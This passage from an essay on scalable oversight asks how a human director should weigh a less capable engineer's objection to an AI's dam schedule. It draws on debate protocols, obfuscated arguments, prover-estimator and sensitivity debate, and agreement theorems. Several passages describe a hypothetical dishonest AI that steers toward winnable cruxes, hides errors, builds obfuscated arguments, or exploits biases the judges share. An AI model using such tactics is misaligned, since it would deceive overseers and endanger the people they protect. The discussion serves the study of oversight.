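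Patel cited an American literacy survey in which more than a fifth of adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, unless they had brain damage, they lacked knowledge, not hardware. But they might first have to learn a whole culture's way of thinking, and they would have to want to. So at the dam, if the engineer needs ten years of preparation and the rains start in six weeks, the director is in much the same position whether or not there is a limit to what the engineer could eventually understand.

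In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a conversation with Harris (2016), Deutsch says that when he consults a doctor whose reasoning he has no time to follow, he assumes that the process behind the advice corrects errors roughly as he would have. Where he doubts that, he gives his own opinion more weight. The Cumbrian farmers judged the scientists partly in this way. They noticed that the scientists had been badly wrong about the three weeks and had never admitted it.

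Chess is a good test of how far teaching can reach, because programs long ago overtook the best players. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, searched its network for patterns of activity that were stronger throughout the better lines, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't have but could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the rest because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

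Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the method doesn't describe them in words. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its moves and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The lowest scorer went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the highest from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

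In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to provoke a black pawn into advancing, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A strong player could easily object that the detour achieves nothing. Its purpose becomes clear several moves later, when White sacrifices the queen and gets the better position, which works only because the pawn has moved. The objector is mostly missing a sequence of moves that a grandmaster can follow once he sees it.

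The results suggest that some of what looks like a fixed limit on understanding is a gap that teaching can close, at least for the strongest players in the world. Schut and colleagues present them only as a proof of concept. The study had four participants and no untaught group for comparison. The players may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because the lesson prompted them to look for strange moves. The researchers had also selected concepts that one machine could teach another, so the study provides little evidence about ideas that resist teaching. The discarded concepts were not necessarily all too hard, since the earlier version of AlphaZero already knew some of them. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the new puzzles, and nobody knows whether more lessons would have helped.

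Another chess program gives some reason to expect a long distance between human concepts and those of a more capable system. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the program's early layers encode human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which account for its stronger play, accuracy falls to 50–65%. Familiar concepts therefore fit the deeper layers poorly, though people might still be able to learn concepts that fit them better.

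In any one case, the director can look at what helps the engineer. If she gets further with every lesson, she was probably missing premises. If she has mastered each page but can't follow the argument when she needs six of them at once, notes or a computer may help her more than another lesson. If nothing helps, she may have reached the limit of what she can understand. But she would also be stuck if the argument were wrong, so being stuck doesn't by itself count against her.

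### Testing whether she followed

The engineer's feeling that she understands the argument is unreliable, so the director needs her to demonstrate her understanding. He can ask her to restate the argument until the AI confirms that she has it right. This is a good way to catch simple misreadings. For example, she may believe that the schedule relies on forecasts ten days ahead when it uses five, and her objection may vanish once she learns this. But people can repeat an argument they don't grasp. An AI that is trying to get the schedule approved could also keep finding fault with her summary for as long as she disagrees, so an independent hydrologist would be a safer judge.

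A harder test is to cover the next page and ask her what should come next. If she can say that the AI must now check what happens when two storms arrive in the same week, she has probably learned its method and not just its sentences. Failing the test is weaker evidence that she hasn't, because a good argument can take a turn that experts wouldn't predict either. The test is perhaps most useful when she predicts the argument correctly for thirteen pages and then expects something different on page fourteen. Either she or the AI has made a mistake there, so the director knows to have that page checked.

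She can also apply the argument to a case she hasn't seen, such as the wet autumn of some earlier year, and say what releases the schedule would call for. Schut and colleagues tested the grandmasters this way, using new puzzles so that they could not rely on memory of the old solutions alone. But the researchers counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, where the program is far stronger than any person. At the dam, where the soundness of the AI's method is in dispute, a high score would show only that the engineer can reproduce the method, including any errors. She might also succeed without being able to explain it, since the grandmasters got better at finding the moves without anyone having put the concepts into words.

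Asking what would remove the objection tests whether any evidence could. The engineer might say that she would withdraw it if gate three opened fully on ten frosty mornings. That answer makes bad faith or a policy of never yielding less likely, especially if she writes it down before anyone tries the gate. It doesn't show that she has understood the forty pages. She could also ask for something impossible, or be unable to name anything because her knowledge comes from long practice. The hill farmers had that kind of expertise, learned by apprenticeship and never written down.

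Even a reasonable request for evidence may go unmet. The farmers who suspected Sellafield asked the agriculture ministry for pre-Chernobyl measurements of caesium on the high hills. According to Wynne, the ministry first referred them to a document with only later data, and then to earlier figures from the coastal lowlands. Nisbet reports that nobody had taken measurements in the nearby uplands. The farmers had identified the evidence that would settle the matter, and their objection survived because that evidence didn't exist.

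An engineer who passes these tests may still be wrong about the schedule. But misunderstanding is a main reason people oppose a sound schedule, and passing makes it less likely, so her false-alarm rate should be lower and her objection stronger evidence. Failing should weaken that evidence only if the test covered the step she is attacking. The Cumbrian farmers would presumably have failed an exam on the chemistry of caesium, but that had no bearing on whether the sheep would thrive behind a fence.

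### Looking for the crux

By this point the engineer may have three or four objections left, and she and the AI could argue about them for a long time. A *crux* is a disputed point that, once settled, would change someone's mind about the conclusion. To find one, the director can ask the engineer whether she would accept the schedule if gate three worked, and ask the AI whether it would withdraw the schedule if the gate stuck in one frost out of ten. If both say yes, he can stop reading and have someone test the gate. If the AI shows that the schedule is safe even with the gate stuck, the gate is a crux only for her, and they need to look further.

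Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, turned this idea into a procedure for AI models, which they call Disagreement Resolution. It works as follows:

1. Two strong models, called consultants, answer a question separately and give their reasons. The experiment keeps only questions on which they disagree and one of them is right.
2. Each consultant reads the other's latest argument and identifies the crux, which can be a premise, an inference or a smaller question.
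3. Each revises its confidence in the light of the crux, then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's.
4. Each writes a new argument, and they repeat the exchange until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker model, acting as judge, reads the whole exchange and gives the final answer.

In the debates that Jiang and colleagues used for comparison, neither model could concede, so the judge always had to choose between two positions that were still being defended. The researchers tested Disagreement Resolution and debate on three sets of expert-level questions, with two pairs of consultants and two weak judges. The judges were right 62.1% of the time after Disagreement Resolution, 49.2% after debate and 19.6% without help. Disagreement Resolution did better than debate in ten of the twelve combinations, but its advantage disappeared with stronger judges.

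Most of the improvement came from the consultants agreeing on an answer between themselves. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so it exercised almost no judgment of its own. The stronger consultant in each pair, answering alone, was right on 64.6% of the questions, so a judge that knew which consultant to trust would have done slightly better by copying that consultant's answers.

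When both consultant models settle on a wrong answer, Jiang and colleagues call it an *agreement trap*. Judging from their figures, this happened on roughly a third of the questions. On every question, one of the two had started with the right answer, so in each trap a model gave up a correct objection. A judge who takes agreement as a sign of truth cannot detect this.

The procedure also assumes that the consultants follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues say that a fundamentally dishonest model would make the procedure about as vulnerable as debate. In the dam example, an AI that wanted its schedule approved could propose a crux it was sure to win, such as the spillway capacity, and keep the conversation away from the gate. The consultants in the experiment were also fairly well matched, unlike the engineer and the AI.

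The director can still use the search for a crux, provided the aim is to find out what to check rather than to reach agreement. He could ask the engineer to write down her crux before the AI replies to it. If she later says she is satisfied, he can check her note to see whether anyone answered the point about the gate.

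## What an objection is worth when nobody can point to the error

Some objections never reach a crux. Suppose the engineer has watched gate three open on ten frosty mornings and has accepted the spillway figure. She still believes the schedule will fail in a bad November, so one of the forty pages must be wrong, but she can't find which one. She has an *unlocated objection*: she claims there is an error somewhere but can't name the step. The director has no page to send to a hydrologist. He can't just dismiss her either, because careful readers do miss errors in long arguments, and mathematicians have believed some faulty proofs for years.

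### What a weak checker can verify in theory

Complexity theory gives some hope that a weak checker can catch a far stronger liar. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a checker with little computing power asks it questions, some of them chosen at random. The checker must accept true claims and, with high probability, reject false ones. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the large class that ideal debate also reaches, a result written as IP = PSPACE. The method turns the computation into algebra, so that a prover who has made one false statement will almost certainly have to make another to answer the next random question. This continues until the checker can test the last statement herself, without needing to know where the original mistake was.

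*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this method doesn't carry over to the dam, where it would let the director question the AI alone and ignore the engineer's failure to find the page. The algebra needs the whole computation written out as a mathematical object, but many steps in a real argument depend on human judgement, such as whether a storm in 1987 is a fair guide to storms now. Theorists model such a judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The proof that IP = PSPACE stops working once the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. Other researchers have since shown that no method with a single prover can work for all such computations. Roughly, if the conclusion depends on all of the oracle's answers being right, the checker has to ask for all of them again.

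Debate avoids this problem by adding a second prover, and its theorem holds with an oracle. But Irving and colleagues allowed their debaters unlimited computing power. In their prime-counting game, one debater, Bob, has to say which half of the range the other, Alice, has miscounted, so he must know the right count for each half. The best counting method they cite takes exponentially longer as the number of digits grows, so a real debater could not play Bob's part for very large numbers.

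Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who worked on debate at OpenAI, had extended the hope to a class called NEXP, where the proof of a claim may be exponentially long. They hoped that if a person could follow each step, the debaters could pick out the few steps that mattered. After trying debate with people, they called this hope overly optimistic in *Debate update* (2020). They concluded that if the debaters can do only a moderate amount of computation, a judge can trust only claims in a much smaller class, MA. For a claim in MA, a prover called Merlin can write out a whole proof of moderate length, and a verifier called Arthur can check it in moderate time with the help of some coin tosses.

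A debate could therefore justify an argument too long for the judge to read, but only if the debaters can search it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a 2023 paper, works within this limit. In its simplest protocol, as described in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one, and the judge checks only that one. The honest debater needs little more computation than the task takes. But Alice must write every step in a form that a person could judge. An AI may reach its answer by shortcuts learned from an enormous amount of data, and the version without shortcuts could be too long for anyone to produce.

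### Errors that neither debater can find

The obvious remedy is for Alice to split her claim into a few sub-claims and expand only the one Bob thinks is false, as in the prime-counting game. This works if Bob knows which sub-claim to pick. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often keep the opponent from knowing which to pick. The result is an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can find.

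Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. The debaters argue about whether it has any factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater runs a standard test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors, and gives a short proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Together these claims imply that it has no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but she would need to be able to factor the number to say reliably which one, at this split and every later one.

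The dishonest debater can likewise reply that some step in the honest proof must be wrong, since his own argument is good, but that he doesn't know which. If the judge keeps expanding both arguments, every step she checks in the honest one will be correct, and so will nearly every step she checks in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic that needs no special number. To defend a false claim *F*, choose some unrelated claim *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

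- *A*
- if *A*, then *F*

The first assertion is wrong if *A* is false and the second is wrong if *A* is true, so exactly one is wrong, but a critic who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't say which. Each assertion can be defended the same way. To support *A*, the explainer can choose another uncertain claim *B* and assert "if *B*, then *A*" and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A*". Doing this for both assertions gives four, of which exactly one is false. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, and somebody who checks a hundred at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it.

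The physics debates matter more because real arguments aren't built from coin tosses. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The debaters argued over harder problems, such as one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer to every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater repeatedly chose a sub-claim that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong. The debater either ended up defending something true or collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the wrong answer easily.

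Honest arguments looked much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that were less than half finished and already had about thirty steps each. The widest disagreement over any final step was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

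The team did not report how often these arguments fooled judges. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that the team had not tested this systematically. The experiments show that people can build such arguments in ordinary language, but not how common the arguments would be in a dispute about a reservoir.

### Why the same words can mean two different things

An honest critic of an obfuscated argument has to say that it contains an error he can't find. A dishonest critic can say the same about a good argument that is too long to check. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one party who calls it trustworthy and another who says it probably contains a flaw. If the critic in a debate has to oppose whatever the other side says, he will make this objection to every long argument, sound or not. The objection then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so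 it gives the judge no evidence about whether the argument is flawed.

The engineer is in a better position because nobody requires her to object, and she has let many schedules pass. Her ratio may be above 1 even though she can't explain why something feels wrong, and a record of her past verdicts would show whether it is. Without a record, the director has to ask what makes her think there is an error.

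The engineer may have a separate reason to think the conclusion is false. The honest debater in the RSA example couldn't fault either step of the dishonest argument, but she had a reliable test showing that its conclusion was wrong. Similarly, the mathematician Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample to a published theorem without finding the mistake in its proof. At the dam, the engineer might add up the water coming in and going out over one wet autumn and find that the reservoir would overflow. Her sum wouldn't locate the error in the argument, but it would be just as definite, and the director could check it without opening the forty pages.

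Or she may only mean that an argument this long is bound to have a mistake in it. That can be a fair point. If each of an argument's 200 steps independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance that at least one is. But the director could have worked this out before she spoke, so it belongs in his prior and her saying it adds nothing. The effect of a wrong step on the conclusion also matters, because an argument can contain several mistakes and still give the right answer.

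### When a failed search counts

The AI's natural reply is that the engineer has had six weeks to find the error and has failed. How far this should reassure the director depends on how likely she was to find an error if there was one. Let *s* be the chance that a search like hers would have found a fatal flaw. If such a search never reports a flaw in a sound argument, then

odds of a flaw after a failed search = odds beforehand × (1 − *s*).

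Suppose the director starts with a 20% chance that the schedule is flawed. If the search had a 95% chance of finding any flaw, finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to about 1.2%. If the search was equivalent to checking a hundred of the 1,024 assertions in the logic example, finding nothing lowers it only to about 18.4%.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if looking in more or less random places would have turned up a flaw if there were one. This can be true because the argument is short, or because it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion. A critic with the right concepts may do better than random search. A mathematician's failure to find a factor of RSA-2048 is almost no evidence that the number has none. But she can usually tell quickly whether a step in the short proof behind the RSA test is right, so if she looks for a mistake there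 and finds none, that is good evidence that there is none. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The difficulty is greater when an expert's confidence that she would have noticed a mistake comes from years of practice, because she may have no way to justify that confidence to a judge.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests testing whether a debater knows what she claims to know. Suppose Alice divides the numbers up to a huge composite number into intervals and claims to know that none of them contains a factor. Bob can secretly multiply two primes, so that he knows which intervals contain the factors, and give the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims to know where the factors are and is wrong, Bob has shown that Alice's claims about intervals can't be trusted, even though he still can't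 factor the original number.

For this trick, Bob needs problems that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. For some puzzles used in cryptography, producing a typical problem with its solution is as hard as solving one, so Bob can't set the test. Alice might also say she doesn't know the answer. A reader raised this, and the reply was that Bob would need some assurance that the test problem and the real one were equally hard, and that nobody yet knew how to formalise this usefully.

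The director could use a crude version of this idea by having an independent hydrologist put ten serious errors into copies of the forty pages and seeing how many the engineer finds. Her failure to find an error in the original is reassuring if she catches nine of the ten, but means little if she catches two, however much weight the AI gives her six weeks. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, though, especially if an AI with bad aims hid the real ones deliberately.

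### Making the defender find the fault

In the debates so far, the critic had to know where the error was. A newer design, first outlined in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), moves that burden to the party defending the claim. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim, and a person judges the last one. In each round, Alice earns more the further off Bob was, provided she got the direction right. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so if an honest Alice finally catches Bob after he has lied for a long time, she more than recovers her earlier losses.

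A debater can answer an obfuscated argument without finding the error in it. Suppose Alice defends a false claim with a hundred steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. Bob gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong, but says that one of them certainly is. Alice then has to say where his numbers are mistaken. She will almost certainly choose a true step, where his estimate was off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing.

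But a dishonest Bob can give the same numbers when all hundred steps are true, and an honest Alice then also earns next to nothing. The protocol can protect her only if her argument is *stable*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines stability with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each correct answer to a sub-claim changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, however the changes are coordinated.

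If a conclusion depends on a hundred sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 100, and Bob can deny the conclusion while giving each sub-claim only a 1% chance of being wrong. If ρ is 4, he must give at least one sub-claim a 25% chance of being wrong to deny the conclusion outright. An honest Alice can point to that sub-claim and collect a substantial reward.

The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, since a dishonest Alice should lose on average whether or not her argument is stable. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the result on any single one can be wrong. It also covers only the existence of a suitable Bob of modest size. The proof builds him by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and training would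 have to find him some other way. The original proof had an error in its definition of stability, which three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed.

In a comment on the 2025 announcement, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always known that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing so without also rejecting good arguments, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, thought many people who knew about the problem had not realised that it threatened only the good arguments, and that they should revise their views.

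Barnes seems mostly right, at least for someone judging a particular argument. If the AI's argument for its schedule is long and delicate, the protocol gives the director a principled reason to reject the argument, but he still doesn't know whether the schedule is sound. He would learn more if the AI could find a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that one exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claim, but leave open how often that is true in practice. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

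Like the original form of debate, the protocol needs players of similar ability and knowledge. Irving confirmed this when a reader asked about a flaw that Alice can see and Bob can't. The engineer is far less capable than the AI, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her.

### A test with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. The players debated whether a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage was correct. Both began as copies of a one-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards. Larger models judged the final sub-claims by majority vote over several checks. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for exposing inaccurate ones.

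Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% throughout training. The prover hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims drifted away from the claim they should have supported, and the estimator gave everything a probability near one half, even though it had access to the passage.

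Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the rules reward and what the training method can learn, and argue that small scale is not the whole explanation. Their evidence is weak, because none of their models could reliably split a claim into relevant parts, which the protocol requires. They also list model size as a limitation and say that the results don't refute the theory. They kept the debates shallow and never included an argument with a deliberately hidden flaw, so they didn't test obfuscation. The study does show that a proof about ideal players doesn't guarantee that real players will learn to play.

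Other debate training has gone better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained language models on mathematics problems, using another model as the judge. When they trained a single model to get higher scores from the judge, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training two models to argue against each other reduced this problem. This suggests debate training can work in some settings, but doesn't show whether it can deal with errors that neither side can find.

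### Objecting that the argument is too sensitive

A critic who can't find the error may still be able to see how much damage one error would do. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, made this a legitimate move in the debate itself. Before it starts, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims and on a limit for ρ, the *sensitivity* of an argument, which measures how easily errors in a few sub-claims overturn the conclusion. It is the same quantity as in the stability condition. The debate then runs as follows:

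1. Alice states her answer, splits the claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If the agreed rule applied to those answers doesn't give her conclusion, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to her answers. If the result is above the limit, he objects and she loses.
3. Otherwise he draws one sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
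4. After *d* levels, a person judges the sub-claim they have reached. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Suppose the AI claims that storm forecasts are reliable five days ahead because most of 99 published studies support this. The agreed rule is a majority vote, and the AI makes 66 sub-claims, each saying that a particular study is sound and supports the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support it, so at least 17 of the 66 sub-claims must be false. If Bob picks one of them at random, his chance of picking a false one is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%, even if he knows nothing about forecasting. The sensitivity is 66 divided by 17, or just under 4.

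If the AI lists only 50 supporting studies, a single bad one overturns the majority. Bob's draw may then have only a 2% chance of picking it, and the sensitivity is 50. If the rule requires every study to be sound, as a proof requires of every step, the sensitivity is 99.

For other rules, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. Whenever reversing the answers to a set of sub-claims would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. Within that constraint, he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is the sensitivity, which mathematicians call *fractional block sensitivity*. He then draws sub-claims in proportion to their weights.

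If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so those answers together weigh at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, so Bob draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend that answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* levels, the chance that one run catches her is at least ρ^−*d*. An honest Alice whose argument stays within the limit never loses, so a single loss exposes a dishonest one. This guarantee holds for every individual question, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate.

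The table shows what 200 runs achieve, where each run ends in one human judgement. The last column gives the chance that the claim is false if Alice wins every run, assuming that chance was 20% before the first run.

| Sensitivity ρ | Depth *d* | Guaranteed chance of detection per run | Highest chance that a false claim escapes 200 runs | Remaining chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
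| 4 | 3 | 1 in 64 | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 95.2% | 19.2% |
| 50 | 3 | 1 in 125,000 | 99.8% | 20.0% |

The engineer could word her objection the same way in the top and bottom rows. In the top row, the 200 runs nearly resolve her doubt, and she would need a new reason to keep it. They barely reduce it in the bottom row, so the AI should not treat its 200 wins there as an answer to her. A 95% chance of catching a false claim takes 191 runs in the top row and about 374,000 in the bottom row. If every claim splits into 99 parts at each of three levels, there are about 970,000 final sub-claims, so even 374,000 runs could be less work than checking them all. The third row shows that a long chain of fairly robust steps can be nearly as hard to check as a short chain of delicate ones.

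A better set of rules would not improve the result in the bottom row. Li and colleagues prove a matching limit for any checker that treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose every step of an argument with *d* levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the final questions are all different. For any checker that asks *m* of those questions, some change to the answers makes the conclusion false but alters the checker's chance of accepting it by at most *m*/ρ^*d*. With 200 questions, a sensitivity of 50 and three levels, this is 0.16 percentage points, so a checker that always accepts the sound argument will accept some false one at least 99.8% of the time. The limit holds even if the checker can see the whole structure of the argument and has an honest Bob to help.

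The limit depends on the checker being unable to see inside the black box. IP = PSPACE shows how much more she can do when she can see inside the computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, because that would mean reading the "code" behind it. A computer can check every step of a purely mathematical argument, as it did with the Riemann proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical sub-claims and debate for the rest.

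Alice can lose on sensitivity even when her claim is true, because there may be no sturdier argument for it. But an argument that needs dozens of human judgements to all be right deserves caution, since people often misjudge things. Chen, Kalai and Xi make the same point about their own method, which lets a checker question a single prover as long as errors in a small share of the judgements can't change the answer. They suggest making arguments sturdier by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority view. A majority vote helps less if those people tend to make the same mistakes.

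The engineer can therefore raise a useful objection without finding the error. She can ask how many of the AI's judgements would have to be wrong before the schedule became dangerous. If the answer is 17 out of 66, the director can have someone check a random sample. If it is 1 out of 50, he can ask the AI for a different argument, or at least stop holding it against her that she couldn't find the wrong judgement.

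All these figures assume that people judge the final sub-claims correctly. If a judge instead gets 2% of them wrong at random, an honest Alice loses about 4 of the 200 runs. In the top row of the table, a dishonest Alice caught at the guaranteed minimum rate loses about 7. A director who sees 5 losses can hardly tell whether Alice is honest, and he would need well over a thousand runs to tell reliably. In the bottom row, the expected losses are practically identical for an honest and a dishonest Alice.

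More runs will average out random errors, but they won't remove a bias that the judges share. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she can steer the debate towards questions that people tend to get wrong. When a reader raised this worry about prover-estimator debate, Irving agreed that systematic bias could make the outcome unsafe even if people judged every branch of the argument. If the hydrologists who judge the last sub-claims all trust storm forecasts too much, the AI could win every run with a schedule that floods the towns.

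## Whether the stronger reasoner may put the objection down to misunderstanding

When the AI has answered every problem the engineer can point to and she still objects, it may conclude that she hasn't understood. Some well-known theorems seem to support this conclusion, because they prove that honest, rational people cannot keep disagreeing once they know each other's opinions. If the AI is sure of its own reasoning, the mistake would seem to be in hers.

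### Why ideal reasoners end up agreeing

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who start with the same prior probabilities and then learn different things must assign the same probability to an event if their current probabilities for it are *common knowledge*. This means that both know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann notes that two people can reach common knowledge by telling each other their numbers and trusting each other.

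The proof starts with the set of possibilities that their common knowledge leaves open. The AI's private information divides this set into groups, and if its 75% is common knowledge, it would give 75% in every group. Its probability over the whole set is then also 75%. If the engineer's 25% were common knowledge too, the same argument would make the probability over that set 25%, which is impossible because they share one prior.

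In a real conversation, hearing one person's probability estimate can lead the other to revise their own. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that if both people keep announcing and revising their estimates, they will agree after finitely many steps, as long as each can distinguish only finitely many situations.

Suppose there are 36 equally likely ways the autumn could go. The AI knows from its forecast whether the weather will be cold or mild, and the engineer knows from trying the gate whether it is stiff. Both know the table of possibilities, but they tell each other only how probable they think it is that the reservoir will cope.

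| | Gate stiff | Gate free |
|---|---|---|
| Cold autumn | 4 cases, and the reservoir copes in 3 | No cases |
| Mild autumn | 8 cases, and it copes in none, because a gate that sticks in mild weather is broken | 24 cases, and it copes in all |

This year the autumn is cold and the gate is stiff. The AI gives an estimate of 75%. It would have given the same estimate in a mild autumn, when 24 of 32 cases are good, so the engineer learns nothing from it. She knows only that the gate is stiff, and 3 of the 12 cases with a stiff gate are good, so she answers 25%. The AI repeats its estimate of 75%. In a mild autumn, it would have inferred from her answer that the gate was broken and lowered its estimate to zero. The engineer can now infer that the autumn is cold, and she raises her estimate to 75%.

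The engineer disagreed when the AI first stated its number and agreed when the AI repeated it, and neither of them made a mistake. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such a disagreement can last for any number of rounds before it suddenly ends. Their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) proves that two rational people could produce any finite exchange of probabilities, including one in which an expert's opinion never changes while a student's jumps about. The only exception is that when one person claims complete certainty, the other must agree at once. A director reading a transcript of ten rounds of disagreement therefore can't prove from the numbers alone that anyone was irrational.

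But long stand-offs of this kind require a coincidence. In the example, the AI's number happened to be the same for cold and mild autumns. If it had been 74% for mild ones, her first reply would have been 75%. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such coincidences have probability zero in their model, and that without them one step is enough to reach agreement. A real dispute that has lasted six weeks probably has some other cause.

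They also found that people can agree without having learned what the other knows. If the AI and the engineer each toss a coin in secret, both will give a 50% chance that the coins match, and they can repeat that estimate forever without learning how the other's coin landed. Telling each other the results would settle whether the coins match. The director should therefore ask for facts as well as probabilities, even when the probabilities agree.

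The time needed to reach full agreement mostly doesn't explain why people disagree, although Aaronson expected to find that it did in *The Complexity of Agreement*. Two people with a common prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, except with probability δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. According to *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004), after they exchange about a thousand bits, roughly a line or two of text, there is less than a 10% chance that they still differ by more than 10 percentage points.

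The computation is much harder than the communication. Aaronson's method for reasoners with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and for the same 10% targets that exponent is of the order of a billion. He calls the method impractical and hopes for a better one. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to people and AI systems, and finds that large numbers of tasks, agents or possible states of the world are basic barriers. The engineer may therefore be unable to update as the theorems require, and so may the AI, since it too has limits.

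### What lasting disagreement shows

The theorems assume that both parties start from the same prior, update correctly, and can trust each other to do so and to report honestly. If a disagreement lasts, at least one of these assumptions has failed. The proof treats both parties identically, so the director can't use it to determine which of them is at fault. The engineer may have misread page nine, or the AI may have ignored what she told it about the gate. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's intelligence still disagree, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias.

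A little distrust can't explain a big disagreement. Cowen and Hanson point out that a rational person's estimate is an average of what they would estimate if something had gone wrong and what they would estimate if nothing had, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose the engineer would accept the AI's 75% if she were sure it was honest, and would stay at 25% if she were sure it wasn't. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dishonest, her estimate should be 70%. To justify an estimate of 30%, she would have to put that chance at 90%.

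Predictable disagreement is another sign that an assumption has failed. Someone who shares the prior and has heard only the numbers should expect the next number, on average, to equal the last one. In the gate example, a listener who had heard the AI's first 75% would expect the engineer to reply 100% two times in three and 25% otherwise, which averages 75%. If the director can tell before every meeting that her estimate will be lower than the AI's, she may be making too little use of the AI's opinion, or the AI may be making too little use of hers.

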